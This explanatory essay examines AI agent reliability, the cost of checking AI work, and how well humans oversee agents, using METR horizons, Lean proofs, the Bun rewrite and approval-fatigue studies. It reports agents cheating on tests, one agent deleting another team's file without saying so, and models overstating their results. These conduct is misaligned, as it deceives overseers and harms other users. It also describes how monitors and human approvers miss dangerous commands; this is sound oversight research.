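AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents speed up its research and where their performance is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model, so the average is a poor guide to either kind of work. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

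In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates of what METR's method would give for the same models. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compared both companies' figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. The ratios imply that the companies' agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

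These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. The horizons were estimated from ECI, an index of general AI ability, rather than measured by METR. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. But real work also includes impossible and badly specified tasks, so companies that deploy agents have to cope with them.

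### From 50% to 99%

Many jobs need success rates far above those METR reports. Toby Ord's model of a constant failure rate, which he no longer thinks describes agents accurately, gives a simple way to estimate horizons at these rates. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

Solving for the task length at which the success rate is *s* gives a horizon of *T* × ln(*s*)/ln(0.5), where *T* is the 50% horizon. The table shows the results for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

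| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 3.5 minutes |

An agent that completes a week's work half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half an hour.

GPT-5, released in 2025, can be used to test the model. From its 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR measured 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The exact size of the gap means little, because 25 minutes falls within Fithian's flat stretch, where a small change in ability changes the horizon a lot. But the horizons METR had measured earlier for other AI systems were also shorter than predicted.

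Differences between tasks could explain the miss. Suppose half the tasks are easier than the rest, and GPT-5 has a constant failure rate within each half. Suppose also that on tasks of two hours and 17 minutes, it completes 90% of the easier ones and 10% of the harder ones. Its average success rate at that length is still 50%, but its 80% horizon for all tasks falls to about 28 minutes, close to what METR measured. For the easier half alone, the 80% horizon would be nearly five hours, roughly ten times as long.

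At a 99% success rate, the choice of curve matters more. Ord's model gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about two minutes. A logistic curve, the kind METR fits, gives about 30 seconds if it passes through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons.

### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy may not be enough to make agents dependable, and that developers should work on reliability directly. METR's results can be read more optimistically, as a sign that agents will soon reach any fixed success rate on tasks of a given length. The task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time have followed very similar trends, and METR expects the same at higher success rates.

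If METR is right, agents reach each higher level of reliability a fixed time after they reach 50% success on tasks of the same length. If horizons double every four months and the ratios between horizons at different success rates stay the same as GPT-5's, agents would reach 80% about ten months after 50%. They would reach 99% after about two years under Ord's model, or nearly three on the logistic curve, and 99.99% after more than four years under Ord's model. These estimates extend a trend well beyond the data and apply only to the kind of software work that METR tests, but they suggest that the demand for reliability delays the use of agents for such work by years rather than decades.

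Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that capable enough models will also be reliable. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but answer that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. This answer is more relevant to researchers than to a company whose task stays the same. Refund requests don't get harder when models improve, so an airline can wait until agents handle them well enough. But each advance brings new and harder tasks within reach, and agents will at first do many of them unreliably. So even if no single task waits for long, some work will always be waiting for better reliability.

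The optimistic reading is weaker for work unlike METR's tests. At OpenAI, agents completed nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, but by Naam's ratios they reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. This gap is wider than GPT-5's on METR's tasks, though the two OpenAI figures may not cover the same models or work. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but OpenAI's agents were working under the conditions in which a company would use them.

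On the GAIA benchmark, newer models were more accurate but mostly worse at signaling which of their answers were wrong. Waiting for more accurate models may therefore not help a company that wants to pass only the doubtful cases to a clerk.

### Cheating differs widely between models

A measured success rate also depends on whether cheating counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) began to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in a test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

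Current models vary widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The Claude and Grok figures below come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

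| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, chance could explain the difference between 0.8% and 1.1%, but not the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how it will behave. A company that tests one model and then switches to another can't assume that the test results still apply. Gray Swan's percentages also won't match the rate on a company's own tasks, which may offer more or fewer chances to cheat.

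Cheating can make an agent look more reliable than it is. In an example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done. Anyone who checked only the free space would have counted the run as a success.

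## What it costs to check an AI's work

In many jobs, an AI can produce work quickly, but a person needs time and expertise to find out whether it is right. For example, when an agent clears files from shared storage, anyone can see in seconds how much space it has freed. Finding out whether it deleted a file that another team needs takes longer, and the checker has to know who uses which files.

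### Doing, checking and repairing

Verification cost is the cost of finding out whether work is right. It is separate from the cost of doing the work and the cost of repairing any errors found. It may take an hour to find a wrong figure in a contract but only a second to correct it. A crack in a bridge may be visible within a minute and still take a year to repair.

In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) define the cost of checking more broadly, as the cost of finding out whether an AI's output is "correct, complete, defensible, and usable in organizational action". Under this definition, an airline would count the records it needs to defend a refund decision later, as well as the clerk's reading time. They treat responsibility separately because a firm may be unable to pass responsibility for a decision to anyone else, even if the decision is easy to check.

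Suppose a clerk takes six minutes to decide a refund, and the AI's drafts are right 90% of the time. The clerk checks every draft, catches every error and redoes the wrong ones from scratch. If a check takes two minutes, the average refund takes 2.6 minutes of the clerk's time. If a check takes five and a half minutes, the average is 6.1, and the clerk would be faster without the AI. Let *C* be the cost of doing the task, *V* the cost of checking it, and *p* the AI's success rate. Delegation saves effort when:

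*V* + (1 − *p*)*C* < *C*

This simplifies to *V* < *pC*. At 90% accuracy, the check must take less than 5.4 minutes, and at 65%, less than 3.9. A more accurate AI allows a slower check, but even at 99.9%, delegation saves no time if checking the work takes as long as doing it. The clerk can save time on such a job only by checking less.

Some checks take a lot of work to set up but little to repeat. If programmers spend 1,000 hours writing automated tests and use them for ten changes, that is 100 hours of work per change. Over 10,000 changes, it is six minutes per change. A firm that already has tests can therefore check an AI's code with little extra work, while a firm without them has to write them first.

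### By hand, checked or unchecked

Real checks miss some errors, and workers can check more or less carefully. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* allows for both. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to the AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task and may still get it wrong. The worker's own success rate is *h*, and *D* is the share of the AI's errors that the check finds. In the model, the AI costs nothing to run.

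| Choice | Chance of success | Cost to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Do it by hand | *h* | *C* |
| Delegate unchecked | *p* | 0 |
| Delegate and check | *p* + (1 − *p*)*Dh* | *V* + (1 − *p*)*DC* |

For each option, the worker multiplies the chance of success by how much more success is worth than failure, then subtracts the cost. The worker picks the option with the highest result.

The share of errors found depends on how much effort the worker spends and how good the worker is at checking, which the researchers call α. In their main example:

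*D* = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*V*)

The checking effort *V* ranges from 0 (no check) to 1 (the most thorough check). A skilled checker (α = 1) finds half the errors with an effort of 0.5 and two thirds with an effort of 1, so the second half of the effort finds far fewer errors than the first. A poor checker (α = 0.1) finds only a sixth of the errors with an effort of 1.

The default assumptions are that the AI is right 65% of the time, the worker is right 75% of the time, and a success is worth 14 units more than a failure. The best choice depends on how well the worker checks the AI's work and how much effort the task takes by hand.

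| Worker | Cost of doing the task | Best choice | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled checker (α = 1) | 1 | Delegate and check | 81% |
| Skilled checker (α = 1) | 3 | Delegate and check | 80% |
| Poor checker (α = 0.1) | 1 | Do it by hand | 75% |
| Poor checker (α = 0.1) | 3 | Delegate unchecked | 65% |

When a task takes 1 unit of effort by hand, the skilled checker spends 0.79 units on checking and an average of 0.21 on redoing the failures. The total is about the same as working by hand, so the AI improves the work but saves no effort. When the task takes 3 units by hand, the skilled checker spends a total of 1.24, so the AI improves the work and also saves more than half the effort.

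The poor checker never gains more than about 0.67 units of value from a unit of effort spent on checking, so checking is not worthwhile. That leaves a choice between working by hand and delegating unchecked. Working by hand raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, which is worth 1.4 units. The worker will put in 1 extra unit of effort for that gain, but not 3.

The result in the last row of the table may differ for the employer. The researchers assume that the employer has 26 units at stake in each task and bears only 30% of the worker's cost. On those figures, the worker gains 1.6 units by delegating the expensive task without checking it, while the employer loses 1.7.

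High checking costs can lead people to use AI without checking its work, which Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) consider a danger for the whole economy. Checking costs therefore delay deployment only if someone insists on the check, or if workers would rather do the job themselves than risk an unchecked error.

### Why small changes can cause abrupt switches

The poor checker does everything by hand when a task costs 1.39 and delegates everything when it costs 1.41. A small improvement in the AI can cause the same switch. If the task costs 1, this worker ignores an AI that is right 67.8% of the time but delegates everything to one that is right 67.9% of the time. The improvement therefore lowers the worker's success rate from 75% to 67.9%.

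The switch is abrupt because every task in the model is alike. If delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating the rest, so the worker delegates either all of them or none. Checking skill, α, has a similar threshold. When the task cost is 1, workers with α below about 0.35 work by hand. Those just above it delegate everything, and their checking effort is about 0.75 per task. They succeed 74% of the time, slightly less often than they would by hand, and save about an eighth of the effort.

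Misjudging the AI's accuracy can also cause a switch. Suppose a poor checker thinks the AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%. This worker will delegate a task that costs 1 and succeed 65% of the time instead of 75%. Another poor checker, who thinks the AI is right only 60% of the time, will keep working by hand until the task costs more than 2.1. A worker on a deadline may also have to delegate a task unchecked if there is no time to do it by hand or check the AI's work properly.

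An employer can pay workers to check, but a small payment has a small effect. In the researchers' example, where the task costs 3, a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort persuades only workers with α between about 0.15 and 0.19 to start checking. For the delegated work to be as good as work by hand, α would have to reach about 0.5. The researchers find that training a worker to check better is usually a cheaper way to meet the employer's standard than training them to do the task faster.

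In a real workplace, AI use would probably rise more smoothly than in the basic model. If the model includes a small cost that grows with the share of work a person delegates, the poor checker starts delegating at 67.9% accuracy and delegates everything only at 69.3%. Workers also face a mixture of easy and hard tasks, which reach their thresholds at different times.

Differences between workers further smooth the rise in total delegation as accuracy improves. In a hypothetical workforce of poor checkers whose costs of doing the task are spread evenly between 0 and 5, 72% delegate without checking when the AI is 65% accurate. With each extra percentage point of accuracy, about another 3% of the workforce does so, until everyone does at 75%. But if a new AI raised accuracy straight from 65% to 75%, all the remaining workers would have reason to switch at once, and any delay would come from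 the time they needed to learn how accurate it was. Differences between workers therefore give little reason to expect an abrupt gain to take effect slowly.

The researchers did not test these predictions, but they applied the model to one clinician in a dataset of chest X-ray readings. With the AI's help, this clinician took about a third less time per case. By the model's estimate, checking took up more than 90% of the remaining time. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. There were only 38 cases, so the last two figures differ by a single case. The example shows how a hospital could estimate checking costs from its own records, but it is too small to support the theory.

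### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can be very hard to find and still be easy to check if someone writes it in a formal language. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians. It is also a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions and earlier results. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) writes that AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers this way, and links to instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model.

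In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts that reported progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, but none of the three had Lean code.

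When a paper has Lean code, a person no longer needs to check each step of the proof but still has to check what the code proves. Xena illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. The natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the two-line version is false. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, though it would reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake, writing down a weaker theorem than the one in the paper, is more dangerous because an AI can prove the weaker theorem and Lean will rightly accept the proof.

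Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. For example, the Lean code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, proves a corollary rather than the main theorem. A reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

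Even finding out what the code proves can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, including about 5,600 lines of definitions that a reader needs to check. The blog's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it, presumably because a mistake in the list would make the statement false and therefore impossible to prove.

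Running the check can also take more computing power than a reader owns. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the same author to look at it. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

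Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. Lean has checked the proofs, but according to the site, people still need to verify that the formal statements match the original ones. This is far less work than checking everything. For the classification theorem, a reader who trusts Lean can skip almost 98% of the code behind the statement.

Even checks that take little effort need someone to do them. Five weeks after OpenAI's release, nobody had finished the necessary tests for many of the papers, although the author had no reason to think any would fail.

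### Rewriting programs against their old tests

Programmers can check a rewritten program with little work if the old version came with good tests, because the new version should behave the same way. The best-documented recent example is Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. In an account published in July, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using Claude to rewrite it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust (Bun, 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025 and benefits if the rewrite is seen as a success.

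Before the rewrite began, Bun's developers already ran automated tests on every change, tested for memory leaks, and used a program that fed Bun unusual inputs around the clock to try to make it crash. They had built these checks to catch human mistakes, but the checks also worked on code from an AI.

*Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the rewrite, in which up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. One agent wrote code, two others looked for errors in it, and another corrected them. Before adopting the new version, the team ran the old test suite on six platforms without removing or skipping any tests, and every test passed. Sumner put the cost at about $165,000 and estimated that the job would have taken three developers about a year by hand.

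The tests missed some regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. The team found 19 and reports that it has fixed them. It also did 11 rounds of security review after the translation. About 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of the automatic memory checks that were a reason for choosing the language.

The new code was used at large scale before its public release. Sumner's team adopted it on May 14, and he wrote that Anthropic's Claude Code had used it since June 17 and that "barely anyone noticed". In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) supports this account, having found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. Bun (2026) announced the stable public version, Bun 1.4, on August 20. The agents wrote the code in 11 days. After the team adopted it, Anthropic put it into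 a major product within five weeks, while other users waited 14 weeks for a stable version. Anthropic could move early partly because it owned both products and could quickly fix anything that broke.

Critics took the long wait as a sign of trouble. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, pointed out in late July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a stable release. He also found that open pull requests (proposed changes not yet accepted or rejected) from Bun's AI bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, listed missed release dates and reported more than 5,000 open pull requests in total. In one month, the bot had made 15,800 commits (saved changes), while Sumner had made 790.

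Judging by these numbers, the agents seem to have been proposing changes faster than the project could deal with them. There were twenty bot commits for each of Sumner's own, so he could hardly have read them all closely. But some of the open requests may be duplicates or abandoned attempts, so their number is a poor measure of the work left for reviewers. The 14 weeks don't measure checking time either, because Bun reports that the new version fixes more than 2,900 issues and adds many features, any of which could have delayed it.

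GitHub did a similar rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer directed most of the work, with support from a team. The project took about three and a half months, produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust and cost about $120,000 in AI use. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. As at Bun, the developers could compare the new program with one that already worked.

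Bun has another unusual advantage. It aims to match the behavior of Node.js, an older and more widely used program, so its developers can use Node.js's own tests. Bun 1.4 passes 403 of the 415 tests for handling web requests but only 22 of the 110 for the tools that inspect a running program. These results show users which parts are ready to rely on. New software usually has no older version to match, so its developers have to decide what the right behavior is before they can write such tests.

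Large companies also find it harder to test their software than Bun's developers do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes organizations whose code spans many projects and programming languages, and whose tests are incomplete or too slow to run in full on every change. Human reviewers were already scarce there before agents began producing code. Companies also can't rely on an agent to report whether it has finished. Jarmak cites an experiment with four models and 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of them.

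### Work that needs an expert's judgment

A new idea in AI research costs more to check than a rewritten program, because someone may have to train models with it to find out whether it works. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI described such a test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but had prior knowledge of the method.

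The models' write-ups overstated their results. This makes checking more work, because a reader who can't trust the summary has to examine the experiments behind it. A mathematician can ignore an AI's opinion of its own proof if Lean verifies it, but there is no equally easy way to check an experiment without an honest report.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents two research questions whose answers the original authors had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Few other people could have judged the work as well, because the original authors had already done the research themselves. A company that wants AI to investigate new questions will often have no such person available. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the results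 show that working code is not enough for sound research.

An older METR trial, from 2025, measured how AI affected people's working time. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. They accepted less than 44% of the code the AI suggested and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup. Checking therefore took substantial time, but other things, such as writing instructions and waiting for answers, must also have slowed them down.

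The trial used models from early 2025, and its main result no longer describes current tools. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The margins of error for both estimates included no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. The follow-up can't show whether the improvement came from better code, faster checking or more practice.

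### Would cheaper checks lead to faster use?

AI has moved quickly into mathematics and programming, where results are often easy to check, and more slowly into open-ended research, where checking takes a lot of work. This pattern fits the idea that the effort of checking holds back deployment, but easy checking also helps developers train better AI, because reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can score the work. Mathematicians and programmers may therefore have adopted AI quickly because it does their work well, and might have done so even if checking had taken more effort.

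Checks that are easy to run also help an agent notice and correct its mistakes as it works. So when a company compares a coding agent with a research agent, the two differ in their training and feedback as well as in how easily a person can check their results.

The studies of AI research don't separate these causes. Epoch AI was able to score the training methods, and it mostly found that the models' methods were not good enough. The experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also rejected the work after examining it. A firm that turned down such results would be avoiding bad research, and an easier check would only have helped it reject them sooner. To show that checking costs delay deployment, a study would need an AI that does equally good work in two fields, one easy to check and one hard.

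OpenAI's manuscripts come closer to allowing that comparison. The same model wrote all of them, in the same field, and more than half had no Lean code. OpenAI released them together, so the lack of an easy check did not delay publication. All three withdrawn papers came from the group without code, but a single error caused all three to fail, so this could easily be chance. Publication is also an early stage of use. A mathematician who wants to build on a result without Lean code still has to read the proof or trust it, and nobody has yet measured whether mathematicians start using the results with code sooner.

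Checking is getting easier. Taylor's instructions let mathematicians use AI to produce the Lean proofs that make their papers easy to check, and Bun's agents looked for errors in one another's code. AI can also write tests for programs that have none. These methods help less when the difficult part is deciding what counts as right. For example, someone still has to compare the theorem in the code with the theorem in the paper. An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the AI that did the work, and if the same system writes both a program and its tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong.

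The link between checking and training is a problem for the argument that checking costs delay deployment. If developers make the fastest progress on work that a computer can score, abrupt gains in capability are most likely where checking is cheap and would do little to slow their use. In fields where checking is expensive, the expense may hold back the capability itself, so slow adoption there would be poor evidence that checking costs delay the use of skills AI already has.

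## How well people check

A shortage of people to check an AI's work may slow its deployment. Even when a company has plenty of reviewers, they may check carelessly and miss errors, which makes deployment less safe. Most of the measurements come from software, where companies log who reviewed each change to a program and how long the review took.

### Too few reviewers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month. They reached that target in the tenth month (He, Agarwal and colleagues, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026). By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. AI did most of the extra reviewing, and each change got less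 human review.

| Share of changes with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Waiting times rose and then fell. At the peak in 2025, nine in ten changes were finished within about 66 hours of the first saved work. For changes that drew written comments from a person, that figure rose from about 63 hours to 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The company reduced overall waiting times by sending fewer changes through careful review, which remained slower than before the rise.

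A queue like this can frustrate a team and limit its output, but it delays each change by only days, while companies often take years to adopt a technology. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit what engineers could spend on it, so its reviewers were probably under more pressure than most.

Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those who were already working before AI-written code arrived, 56% found keeping up with reviews harder than before and 22% found it easier. Reviews that fell short of the reviewer's own standards had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. One developer said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9% of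 the people invited gave usable answers, and those with strong feelings about reviewing may have been more likely to reply.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports much larger effects. In its 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes and took 91% longer to review them, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites newer Faros data on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, median review time rose by 441.5% and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani warns that Faros has a commercial interest in such findings. When he and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones took only about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion.

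In public software projects, skipping review is partly an old habit. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of AI-written changes in popular GitHub projects got no review. But in projects with changes from both people and AI, 29% of the AI-written ones went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. By their counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind. But about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

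### One dangerous command

More reviewers would help only if they noticed errors. Anthropic tested whether people do, using Claude Code, which in manual mode asks for permission before it runs commands or edits files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes how the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

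Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check stayed equally good throughout.

People added almost nothing to the automated check. Only six testers refused a command that the check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that were hard for the AI to catch seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

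In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action. They aren't necessarily careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one request in a thousand were dangerous. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. Plans come up less often than permission requests and determine whether users get what they want. Users may reject many plans as a matter of taste, however, so the 39% doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one.

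A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told the tool to stop asking about a type of command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) blames "approval fatigue", in which people who approve requests often enough stop paying attention to what they are approving. The habit also spreads through shared files. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examined 1.53 million sets of reusable instructions for agents and found that about one in 17 loosened human control.

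The experiment has several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits if customers let Claude work without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm. A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action, though presumably some of those blocks were correct.

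Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that agreed to share their data, so the figures don't show how often either mode leads to harm in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

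### Automation bias and lost skills

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how it leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag. Research on the bias long predates language models. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and traced the bias to how people divide their attention.

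Effort also affects how well people check, as the formal model of checking would predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct mistakes in an AI's suggestions when doing so took extra work. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can make people rely on the AI more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

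People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the US Military Academy and the general public on an identification task with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment didn't test whether they would notice a problem the AI hadn't mentioned, which is a large part of a reviewer's job.

Expertise and motivation seem to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers 13 studies of the bias, of which nine found it and four did not. The four that did not find it all had experts doing realistic tasks, while many of the others used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Anthropic's testers were professionals, but they had no stake in the code either. Developers protecting their own company's systems would probably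 catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, though they too would have to stay alert through dozens of harmless requests.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people get worse at overseeing agents over time because using them wears down the skills that oversight needs. They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that operators of a more capable system get less practice and so are less prepared when they have to step in. A programmer who no longer writes code may gradually lose the ability to spot its flaws. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals will reward the wrong behavior.

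The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. A drop from 17% to 5% within one session shows that people are losing attention rather than the ability to program. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for skill loss mostly on studies of other kinds of AI use and on developers' own accounts. Newman and colleagues add indirect evidence. They report that 62% of developers said reviewing felt less like a chance to mentor the author than it used to, so junior programmers may be learning less from it.

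Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that search engine users get a document to judge, whereas agent users have to authorize a step in a long plan already under way. This explains why overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Their proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, planting known errors to test their attention, rotating them between jobs, and making them practice without AI. All of these take working time, so better oversight would also raise the cost of checking.

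### What a required signature does

A shortage of reviewers can lead to careless checking, because a reviewer with too much to read can read less of it. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to check a change properly, and so can check 16 in an eight-hour day. If 40 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 24 a day. The reviewer can keep up by spending 12 minutes on each, but will miss more errors. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that reviewers under time pressure are more likely to miss defects, approve changes as a formality or leave them unreviewed.

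A rule that a person must sign off on every AI action can therefore slow deployment without making it safer. At the 5% catch rate that Anthropic measured late in a session, 95 of 100 dangerous commands would get through, and the user would still have to stop for every harmless one. Once reviewers sign without reading, most of the delay disappears too, and the check has lapsed without anyone deciding to abandon it. Osmani makes this point about the Faros data, where unreviewed changes became normal because reviewers couldn't keep up.

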